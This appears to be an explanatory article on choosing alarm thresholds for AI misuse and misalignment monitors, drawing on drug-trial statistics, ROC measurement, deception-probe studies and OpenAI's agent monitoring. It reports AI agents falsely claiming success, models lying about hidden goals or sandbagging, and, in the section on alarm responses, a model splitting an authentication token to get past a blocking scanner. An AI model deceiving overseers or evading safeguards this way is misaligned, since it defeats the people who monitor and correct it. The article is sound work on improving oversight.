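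| Disease | Severity | Cost ratio | Best cap on approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% |

The standard 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. The journal version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

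Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from the 2.5% standard to the ratio it implies between the harms of the two errors. If a trial has an 85% chance of recognizing an effective drug, their formula implies that approving a useless drug is about four times as bad as rejecting a good one. That ratio would suit a disease milder than any of the 25. But if the trial is large enough to have a 95% chance, the same standard implies a ratio of only 1.8. They point out that the true ratio shouldn't depend on how many patients a trial enrols. The 2.5% standard therefore isn't based on a consistent weighting of the two errors.

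Their figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If 60% of drugs for pancreatic cancer worked instead of 50%, the best cap would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. Two regulators with identical values could choose caps that far apart because they disagree modestly about the base rate. Using 0.07 for every drug is also crude, since a toxic cancer drug can do much more harm than an average treatment.

*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) bases the weights on a survey that asked people with heart failure to compare a device's risk of death or complications with extra years of life. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, their answers led to a 3.2% cap on the false-positive rate. The cap could fall below 2.5% for risk-averse patients or riskier devices. Device makers helped pay for the study and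 would gain from looser standards, but 3.2% is only slightly looser than the standard 2.5%.

Another objection to very loose caps is that the regulator's threshold affects which drugs companies bring forward, as *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science (2023)* argues. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, testing a useless drug is profitable on average whenever its chance of approval exceeds 5%. With a cap well above that, nearly all approved drugs could be useless. The paper recommends a cap of one quarter of the ratio of trial cost to reward, or 1.25% in this example, which would keep useless drugs below 25% of approvals. A similar effect is likely with misuse monitors. If attackers learn that a monitor misses many attacks, more of them will try, so a developer who raises the threshold should expect the base rate of misuse to rise too.

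### The case for leaning against misses

In *The smoke detector principle*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018) explains why the body so often raises false alarms, such as panic attacks when there is no danger. He imagines someone who hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. Someone who runs from noises with exactly that chance will find there was no lion 99 times in 100, but will still be following the best policy.

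Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, extends this reasoning to beliefs. If one kind of mistake has been more harmful than the other over people's evolutionary history, natural selection can favor a bias towards the less harmful mistake, even if people then make more mistakes in total. A judgment that looks irrational because it leads to more errors may therefore be sensible given how harmful each kind of error is.

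The main reason to weigh misses more heavily for AI monitors is that some are irreversible, such as a miss that leads to the release of a pathogen. A user blocked by a false alarm can rephrase the question or use another tool.

Nesse presents the smoke-detector principle as a special case, however, which applies when an organism loses little by responding and a lot by failing to respond. Immune responses can be more damaging. According to *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19*, they occasionally overshoot and harm the patient, although drugs that dampen them have mostly failed or done harm in severe infections, which suggests that overreaction is rarer than doctors supposed. Passing a request to a weaker model is comparable to running from a noise, but closing a user's account or shutting down a hospital's software agent does more harm, so a monitor that triggers either of those should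 have a higher threshold. The principle also gives only the direction in which to move the threshold. A developer who knows that false alarms do little harm still doesn't know whether to accept ten of them per miss or ten million.

A related argument among AI alignment researchers recommends more "false negatives" and fewer "false positives" when judging which methods of making advanced AI safe are worth trying. Here, a positive is a method that researchers judge will work. A false positive is a method that they trust but that fails, perhaps disastrously, which corresponds to a miss by a monitor. A false negative is a sound method that they never try, which corresponds to a false alarm. The argument therefore gives more weight to avoiding misses than to avoiding false alarms, although its wording suggests the opposite.

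One objection is that rejecting a method can also be risky. If careful researchers hold back, careless ones may build the same technology first, so the risk of trying a method has to be compared with what would happen if it were rejected. Even the argument's proponent makes an exception when caution would leave only methods too weak to work. Monitors raise the same problem if an alarm blocks people building defences.

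### If a miss seems infinitely bad

Some people feel that no number of false alarms could justify missing a bioweapon. Taken literally, this makes a miss infinitely worse than a false alarm. The monitor should then flag any session with a nonzero chance of being harmful, which means every session. Very large finite ratios have nearly the same effect. If a miss is a billion times as bad as a false alarm, the best setting in the running example flags 94% of harmless sessions. Treating a miss as infinitely bad also makes it impossible to compare imperfect monitors, because missing 1% of attacks and missing 50% both have an infinite expected loss.

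The possibility of catastrophe need not make the harm from a miss infinite, because the rule uses an average over all misses, and most misses lead to nothing. Suppose an attack could kill ten million people, but only one missed session in a million would lead to such an attack. The expected toll is then ten deaths per miss, which is terrible but finite. False alarms can also contribute to catastrophes, for instance by delaying a vaccine in a pandemic. If the harms from both errors were infinite, their ratio would be undefined and the rule could not be used to set a threshold.

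People's behavior also suggests that their ratios are finite. Many of Boone's participants who had refused to trade were willing to after seeing the harms. A developer that releases a model with an imperfect monitor has accepted some misses in return for the model's benefits, whatever it says about the value of preventing them.

A party that still rejects any trade between misses and false alarms can limit that refusal to one subject, as Anthropic roughly did with biology and chemistry at the launch of Fable 5.

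### The case for leaning against false alarms

False alarms deprive people of benefits and can also drive people away. *The WISDOM Study*, an article on breast cancer screening, reports that a single false positive mammogram can cause distress for up to three years and reduce later attendance by 37%. But in one set of telephone interviews in the review of screening preferences, hearing about 25 false positives for each life saved did not change people's willingness to attend. People's answers about false alarms in the abstract may not predict what they do after experiencing one.

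The comparison with screening fits agent monitors better than chatbot monitors. A woman who stops attending screening loses her own protection, and a company that switches off an annoying monitor is likewise exposed to its own agent's mistakes. An honest chatbot user who moves to a less guarded model loses whatever made the first model better, but creates no new danger to the public.

Switching matters more when malicious users can do it too, because an alarm prevents less harm if a blocked attacker may succeed elsewhere. Suppose that half of blocked attackers do, and that losing frustrated customers doubles the cost of each false alarm. A cost ratio of 10,000 then falls to 2,500. In the running example, the best setting would produce 3,200 false alarms a day instead of 11,700, and 3.9 misses instead of 2.3. If no other available model can help with a particular attack, a developer cannot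 use this argument to justify a higher threshold.

### Why honest parties still differ

Each party tends to give more weight to the error that would hurt it. *Fairness On The Ground (2021)* points out that in cancer treatment both errors fall on the same patient, but when a platform filters content, a false positive mainly hurts the publisher and a false negative hurts the reader. Similarly, Montazerhodjat and Lo note that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about a drug's side effects than the drug company does, since its shareholders would pay for a wrongful death lawsuit.

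A party's ratio is hard to predict from its role alone. In Boone's experiment, patients tolerated more false alarms than professionals did. *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* found something closer to the opposite. The rate at which a test correctly clears healthy people carried 32.8% of the weight in the choices of people eligible for screening, but only 9.1% in physicians' choices. These percentages depend on the range of options in the survey, so they don't convert into ratios of this kind, but they are still a good reason to ask each party instead of guessing.

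People also weigh errors differently because they see different errors. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, surveyed 1,550 Finns about software that screens passengers' booking data for terrorists and other serious criminals. Respondents considered a false alarm rate of 14.7% legitimate for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel, even though the consequences for a flagged passenger were the same. The paper cites an estimate that a system that is 99.9% accurate would flag 500,000 innocent passengers a year in the EU. At a false alarm rate of 14.7%, the number would be over 70 million. Finns' high trust in their authorities may explain some of this tolerance, but Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar also question whether people can take account of privacy harms to others.

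Blame can lead a party to weigh errors differently from how society would. A regulator that approves a dangerous drug can expect criticism from identifiable victims, while few people will know that a rejected drug would have saved them. A developer is in a similar position if the press can trace an attack to its model but nobody can trace a delayed treatment to its classifier's false alarms. Legal penalties for misses strengthen the incentive to avoid them. An official may still be sincere in regarding the error that would end their career as the worse one.

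An interviewer can partly separate these influences by asking each party two versions of the same paired choice, one about the errors' effects on that party and one about their effects on everyone. It also helps to ask separately how common each party thinks harm is, because better data could settle a disagreement about that.

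## Building the detector and measuring its errors

Once a company has decided how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, it can apply that ratio during training by penalizing the detector more for misses. Or it can train the detector with equal penalties for both errors and apply the ratio when it sets the threshold.

### Training with or without the cost ratio

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found on both tasks they tested that a detector should not be trained on the same objective by which people will judge it. Many engineers assume that it should, so they build the ratio into training.

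The first task was to detect diseases in chest X-rays with a neural network. The second was to sort everyday pictures into categories with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. For each task, Autor and colleagues picked one class, such as pneumonia, and gave it 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one network with these weights and one without, then used a formula to adjust the unweighted network's probabilities to the same weights.

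They compared the two networks by their weighted loss on new images. Loss is a penalty that grows as a network gives the right answer a lower probability, and the first network had trained to minimize this same weighted loss. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Class given extra weight | Loss with the ratio in training | Loss with the ratio applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
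| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (fluid or other matter in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

For every class except infiltration, the worst neutral run beat the best weighted run. The final decisions improved less, because a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold. The score for correct classifications rose by 5.8% for pneumonia, 2.3% for pneumothorax and less than 1% for the everyday pictures, and stayed the same for the other two diseases.

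Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things a network learns in training, how to tell cases apart and which answer to give. The weights improve its choice of answer but weaken its ability to tell cases apart. With only two classes, a 99-to-1 weighting multiplies the odds of pneumonia in the network's best answer by 99, so that answer is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. The network gains very little from learning to distinguish the two X-rays, since it should give nearly the same answer to both. If all the weight fell on pneumonia, the best answer would be 100% for every X-ray, and the network would gain nothing from telling them apart.

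A company can also use the formula in reverse. If its detector was trained at 99 to 1, it can divide the detector's odds by 99 and convert the result to ordinary probabilities, though this won't recover distinctions the detector never learned. Leaving out the ratio altogether is worse than either method. Autor and colleagues found that the neutral network, with its probabilities unadjusted, did significantly worse on the weighted measures than the network trained with weights.

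Neither task involved monitoring an AI system, and the result may not fully carry over. Both tasks had many classes, while a monitor usually has two, harmful and harmless. Earlier research on two-class problems, which Autor and colleagues cite, found that the stage at which errors were weighted made little difference. Their theory also allows for exceptions, because weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn about cases with extreme probabilities, and almost every chatbot session has an extremely low probability of harm. But only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, and neutral training still performed better.

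Neutral training seems the better default. It did at least as well on average in every comparison, and parties that weigh misses and false alarms differently can share the resulting detector. A company with enough labelled data can train both versions and compare them under its own weighting.

### Why rare harm requires very low false alarm rates

The company then has to measure how often the detector errs, and which part of the ROC curve it needs to measure depends on how rare harm is. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed this for network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of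 1 in 1,000, which sounds low, 98% of its alarms would be false.

Half of alarms are real when the false alarm rate is about equal to the base rate times the detection rate. The monitor in the running example could reach that point only at a threshold so high that it missed 98% of the harmful sessions.

At a cost ratio of 10,000, the best threshold for that monitor produces alarms of which only about 1 in 1,500 is real. Such low precision may be acceptable if an alarm does little harm, but not if a person has to read each one. A second monitor can help by checking only what the first one flags. The base rate among those cases would be about 1 in 1,500 instead of 1 in 100,000, so the second monitor could have a far higher false alarm rate than the first without producing more alarms than people can read, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes.

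### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

Researchers often summarize a detector by the area under its ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the area covers the whole curve, including false alarm rates of 30% or 80% that hardly any company would accept.

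Detectors with the same AUC can therefore catch very different shares of harmful sessions at a low false alarm rate. The monitor in the running example has an AUC of 0.983 and catches 46% of harmful sessions at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the harmful scores were twice as spread out, with a higher average that kept the AUC the same, it would catch 80% at that rate. If they were half as spread out, again with the same AUC, it would catch 8%.

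Tests of real detectors show similar gaps. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure, for example with a message from someone in authority. Some agents then falsely reported success. A probe for such false reports had an AUC of 0.979, but its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold. The probe caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a false alarm rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. A company that saw only the AUC would not know that lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% could lose it about four-fifths of its detections.

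*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme case. A probe for predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in its data had an AUC of 0.922. At a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. On two other benchmarks, detectors with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64% and 72% of cases at thresholds set for the same rate. A high AUC therefore doesn't show whether a detector will perform well at a chosen threshold.

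It is more informative to report the detection rate at the false alarm rate the company intends to use. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compromises by reporting the area under the curve only up to a false alarm rate of 10%. This leaves out most of the irrelevant part of the curve, but a company that needs a false alarm rate of 0.1% would still learn little from the result.

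A false alarm rate also needs a unit, such as a turn or a session. Zhang and colleagues set their rate per turn, but an agent may take many turns to finish a task, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than the stated rate. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Real checks on the same task are rarely independent, so the true figure will usually be lower, but it can't be calculated from data on single checks alone. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* sets its thresholds for whole sessions, because "a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise benign session".

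### How many test cases a claim needs

A monitor that catches all 300 harmful cases in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero. If the miss rate were p, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if n tests produce no misses, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

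To show that a miss rate is below 1%, a company needs to test the detector on 299 harmful examples without a miss. To show that a false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 harmless examples without a false alarm.

These are minimums because they assume the monitor makes no errors. With one error, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3, so the company would need about 470 or 630 examples to support the same 1% claim. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a miss. A company that wants to prove a given bound should plan for either a monitor much better than that bound or many more tests.

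The rule also applies to other people's results. The probe that Zhang and colleagues tested caught all 37 deceptive runs at its loosest setting, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 8%. At the strictest setting it caught seven of the 37, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The probe that caught none of Gao's 38 cases might catch up to 8% of such cases. Gao had decided beforehand that the test would need at least 40 cases and labels the result as having insufficient support.

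Harmless examples are much easier to collect than harmful ones. The company in the running example sees 300,000 harmless sessions in about seven hours, and it only has to check the ones the monitor flags. Collecting 300 harmful sessions would take a month even if the company could recognize every one. In practice it overlooks some, and those are the ones it most needs for measuring the miss rate. Most developers therefore write their own harmful examples or pay people to attack the system. The resulting bound on the miss rate applies only to attacks like those in the test.

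The examples must also be independent. A thousand rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than the original. In one of Gao's tests, many examples came from the same templates, leaving only 23 independent harmless cases. By the same formula, even a false alarm limit of 10% requires 29 such cases, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. Without that check, the test would have shown a false alarm rate of zero.

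### How well deception probes work

Deception probes show how much these details matter, because several groups have retested the same method. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The researchers instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then feed it the beginning of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", as if it were the model's own answer. They train a linear classifier on the model's activations to tell which instruction the model had received. They cut the statement short so that the probe can't simply learn whether it is true.

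The probe did well on different kinds of deception, with AUCs above 0.96 when models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. In the best-known result, it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. It also flagged some completely honest answers.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the scores of each answer's tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless answers score above it. The code instead set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this without changing the probe, the detection rate in one role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

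In other tests, performance depended on the kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues applied the original method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The average AUC was 0.689. The probe was nearly perfect (0.984) on a set where the model was plainly told to lie, but worse than guessing (0.374) on one where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew.

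They then trained probes with many different pairs of instructions. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised the average to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, so this is an upper bound on what choosing in advance would achieve. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of data reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations evidently contain the information needed to detect deception, but a probe trained on one kind often fails to find another. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception they fear and deploy a probe for each. This agrees with Neyman and Pearson's point that there may be no single test that is best against several alternatives.

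Averages over easy and hard cases can hide the same problem. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on two models. When the researchers separated the lies by origin, the detector recognized lies the models were told to tell almost perfectly, but it could barely distinguish the truth from spontaneous lies, which are the ones a developer would mainly care about.

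Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie about hidden behavior, such as inventing citations or deliberately doing badly at maths. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. A newer probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82. Part of its advantage came from the test's design, because Cooney and colleagues had used the chain of thought to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied.

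The AUC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. But a detector with an AUC of 0.75, and scores equally spread for lies and honest answers, catches only about 8% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The AUC and the balanced accuracy describe much the same performance, and the balanced accuracy is closer to what a company would experience at a strict threshold.

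*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports somewhat better results on models with hidden goals. Three detectors caught a median of 39% to 43% of the models' lies about their goals at a 2% false alarm rate. One detector, which asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and used its reply, did about as well as the other two. However, the researchers trained the probes separately for each model, which a developer may not be able to do when a model's goals are unknown.

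#### Doubtful labels

All these figures are valid only if the researchers labelled the deceptive and honest answers correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has enough examples with reliable labels. A model that says something false may be repeating a trained response without aiming to mislead anyone, or playing a character the prompt called for. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes, in which case the false statement is sincere.

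Wrong labels distort both error rates. When Cooney and colleagues used a model to recheck one widely used set of answers, its labels differed from the originals on 13% of the answers labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies. If the new labels are right, a perfect detector would appear to miss a third of the lies. Some of the poor results above may therefore understate how well the detectors work, and probes that detect role-play instead of lying may account for some of the good results.

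Misuse is easier to label than deception, since people can usually judge a request without knowing what a model believes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that misuse probes for Google's Gemini models cost far less to run than a separate language model, but still become less reliable when real inputs differ from the training examples. Measured miss rates also depend heavily on how difficult the test cases are.

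### Guaranteeing a chosen error rate

Some newer methods start from the error rate a company is willing to accept and find a threshold that satisfies it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use an approach called risk control. To limit false alarms, a company first scores a set of n harmless examples that it didn't use for training. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which

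(number of harmless examples flagged + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

(Schirmer and colleagues score safety instead of danger, so their alarm goes off when a score is too low, but the reasoning is the same.) With a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag up to nine of 999 examples. The added 1 allows for the next case, which the company hasn't seen.

This guarantee holds on average. If many companies followed the procedure, each with its own sample, their false alarm rates would average no more than 1%, but some would be higher. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. With an exact binomial calculation, the company could flag only four of the 999 examples, which would raise the threshold and make the monitor miss more. The stricter version also needs at least 299 examples to support a 1% limit, which is the rule of three again, while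 the average version needs only 99.

The same procedure can limit the miss rate if the company uses harmful examples instead. But limiting one error rate does not guarantee that the other will be low. Schirmer and colleagues' false alarm limits held on two collections of harmful conversations. A checker trained for the first collection's kind of data caught nearly all the harmful cases there, while a general-purpose checker caught below 80% on the second. In a further test on errors in mathematical reasoning, with a false alarm rate of about 30%, a specialized checker caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while a signal based on the model's own confidence, which needs less compute, caught about half.

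*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) instead limits the share of harmful cases among those the monitor lets through. It studies small models that return a score instead of text and that vendors describe as well calibrated. The scores were well calibrated on some tasks and poorly on others. Where calibration is poor, a company that wants at most 5% of the cases it lets through to be harmful can't rely on blocking everything with a score of 5% or more. With simple ways of choosing the threshold, the harmful share exceeded the limit in about half of the settings.

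Messoudi and Mansar's preferred method, Learn Then Test, tries a list of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. For each threshold, it counts the harmful cases among those let through and calculates the probability of seeing that many or fewer if the true share were exactly at the limit. It accepts thresholds while this probability is small enough and stops at the first one that fails. If no threshold passes, the system blocks everything. The method exceeded the limit in 7.8% of settings, in line with the 10% chance of failure they had allowed.

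Their guarantee makes sense for their safety and moderation datasets, in which between 44% and 67% of cases are harmful, but it is almost useless when harm is rare. In the running example, only 0.001% of sessions are harmful, so a company could let every session through and still easily meet a 5% limit. To guarantee a miss rate of 1% this way, it would need to set a limit of roughly one missed harmful session in ten million sessions and, by the rule of three, check about 30 million sessions and find no misses. A company that wants to limit misses should test on harmful examples.

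All these guarantees also assume that future cases will resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Gao found that thresholds intended to keep false alarms at 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new test cases. In misuse monitoring, the assumption is especially doubtful for misses, because attackers change their methods while most honest users don't. A company can reasonably trust a guarantee on false alarms if it keeps checking it against recent traffic, but it should assume that a guarantee on misses covers only the attacks it has already collected.

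### Measuring misses in live traffic

OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents on a larger scale than any test set. According to a March 2026 article in SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor had covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

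These numbers limit the false-alarm rate to at most about one in 10,000 runs, even if every moderate alert was false. Precision can't be calculated from them because the report doesn't give the number of real alerts among the 1,000. They are also little help in estimating misses, since the absence of top-level alerts could mean either that no agent schemed or that the monitor missed the scheming. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended traffic.

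Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would rarely find a miss. At the best threshold for a cost ratio of 10,000, the monitor in the running example misses about 2.3 harmful sessions a day among the 988,000 it doesn't flag. Reading 10,000 of those would give about a 2% chance of finding a miss. Reading sessions that score just below the threshold is more efficient, because the band within one standard deviation below it contains 9% of all sessions but more than 80% of the misses. However, this works only for misses the detector almost caught. A kind of harm it doesn't recognize at all could receive a very low score.

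OpenAI had two other sources of evidence. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported through separate channels, and some they hadn't. The reports are an independent check, because employees noticed the problems without the monitor. The strength of this check depends on the number of reported incidents, which the article doesn't give. Thirty incidents would put the miss rate below about 10%, but only for behavior conspicuous enough for a colleague to notice.

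The monitor also scored perfectly on a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several ways. The company says better estimates will require more targeted evaluations and more deliberate attacks on the monitor by its own testers.

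## Choosing what an alarm sets off

A company can't calculate a cost ratio until it knows what an alarm will set off, because the response determines both the harm a false alarm causes and the harm a correct one prevents.

The table applies the threshold rule to five responses in the running example. Failing to stop a harmful session is still as bad as wrongly blocking 10,000 harmless ones. The figures for how bad the other outcomes are, and for the share of harm each response prevents, are assumptions for illustration. The ban's share is 300% because it also stops two later harmful sessions by the same user.

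| Response | Cost of a false alarm (wrongful block = 1) | Harm a true alarm prevents | Cost ratio | Threshold | False alarms a day | Harmful sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the session | 0.001 | 1% | 100,000 | 1.50 | 66,800 | 93% |
| Fall back to a weaker model | 0.2 | 90% | 45,000 | 1.77 | 38,700 | 89% |
| Block | 1 | 100% | 10,000 | 2.27 | 11,700 | 77% |
| Human review afterwards | 3 | 30% | 1,000 | 3.04 | 1,200 | 49% |
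| Ban the user | 1,000 | 300% | 30 | 4.20 | 13 | 11% |

If the company switched from blocking to banning but kept its threshold of 2.27, it could ban up to 11,700 innocent users a day.

### From a log entry to a ban

Logging interrupts nobody, though a false alarm still takes up some storage and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy. A true alarm prevents harm only if someone later uses the record, for example to connect several suspicious sessions. Logs also help the company improve its monitor, because a request that goes ahead can show whether the suspicion was right. Qian (2026) notes in *Removable Defects* that a system that successfully diverts dangerous cases stops producing the labeled catastrophes its detector needs for training.

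Asking the user to confirm an action takes a few seconds when the alarm is false. It can prevent nearly all the harm if an agent has misunderstood its instructions, since the user knows whether they wanted a folder deleted, but it prevents almost none if the user is the attacker. People who are asked often also learn to click "yes" without reading.

Human review takes time, and how much harm it prevents depends on how soon someone looks. At three minutes each, the 11,700 false alarms a day in the blocking row would take 585 hours to review. OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents requires far less labor. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) describes roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about seven a day.

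When an alarm switches the user to a weaker fallback model, as at the launch of Fable 5, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models. The harm prevented also depends on that difference, because a fallback model that can help with an attack prevents little. A company that upgrades its fallback model should therefore recalculate both the user's loss and the harm prevented.

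Pausing an agent keeps its work and prevents whatever it would have done next. A false alarm delays the work by a minute if someone is available to respond and by a whole night if nobody is. It can do more harm if the agent stops halfway through a task that is unsafe to leave unfinished, such as moving a database.

After a block ends a request, a user or an agent can rephrase it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, the model split the token in two and reassembled it while the program ran. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor conservative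 and later tuned it to interrupt less often.

A ban prevents the user's future attempts as well, unless they open another account. An innocent user who is banned loses everything they did through the service, so a company should want much stronger evidence than a single high score before banning anyone. Reporting an innocent user to the police can do even more damage.

A company can also combine responses, using mild ones for moderate scores and severe ones for high scores. It should move up to a more severe response when

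probability of harm × extra harm prevented > probability of no harm × extra cost of a false alarm.

Adding a mild response is a reason to raise the threshold for the severe one. In the running example, sending a session to the weaker model leaves 10% of the harm. Blocking the session instead prevents that remaining harm, worth 1,000, but adds 0.8 to the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only when the odds of harm exceed 0.8 to 1,000, which corresponds to a score of 2.96. Sessions scoring between 1.77 and 2.96 should go to the weaker model. The company would then block only about 1,500 harmless sessions a day instead of 11,700, and its total cost would fall by about a third, from 35,000 to 23,600.

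### When the alarm comes after the action

The same alarm can disrupt some users more than others, as in OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for customers, which covers its Astra models. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, an alarm in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may only pause the conversation. The user can open the findings, compare them with what they wanted, and in some cases let the agent continue. The monitor stays on and can pause the agent again. On mobile, or for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the conversation ends without a detailed explanation.

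Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can't resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI tells them to stop the agent's remaining actions, keep the records, and not retry automatically. Depending on how the developer connects, the monitor may be able to stop the agent or only send an alert. Requests through the older Chat Completions interface get no misalignment monitoring.

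Suppose an alarm stops the conversation in the API but briefly pauses it in the app, and losing a conversation is 20 times as bad as a brief pause. If d′ is 3 and a true alarm prevents the same harm in both, the API threshold should be one standard deviation higher than the app threshold. A single threshold would either interrupt API customers too often or miss too much in the app.

Because the monitor works asynchronously, the value of a true alarm depends on how fast the agent does harm. If an agent is leaking 1,000 customer records at one per second and the monitor takes a minute to react, the alarm can save 940 of them, but it comes too late if the agent deletes a database with one command. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. It also warns that an alert marked as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, so the customer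 still has to check whether the agent stopped.

Even late alarms can be useful to the developer. OpenAI runs this monitoring on all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. It regards the model's own alignment as the main protection, and values monitoring partly because it shows how OpenAI's models misbehave. A developer can learn this without stopping the agent, so a company that mainly wants to learn about misbehavior could log at a low threshold and stop agents only at a higher one.

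### Deferring the doubtful cases

Besides stopping an agent or letting it continue, a company can defer the case to someone who knows more, though deferring has drawbacks too. The engineer C. K. Chow studied this choice in 1957 for machines that recognize characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) sets out the best rule and how errors fall as the machine defers more cases. This literature calls deferring a case "rejecting" it, which means declining to decide rather than blocking. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of a tumor diagnosis that a classifier should leave to a specialist.

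Deferring to a reviewer replaces the single threshold with two. Suppose a company's agent does long programming jobs. Stopping it by mistake wastes $500 of work, a harmful action that nobody stops costs $50,000, and a review costs $20. If the agent waits for the reviewer and the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are as follows.

| Probability of harm | Let the agent continue | Stop it | Ask a reviewer |
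|---|---|---|---|
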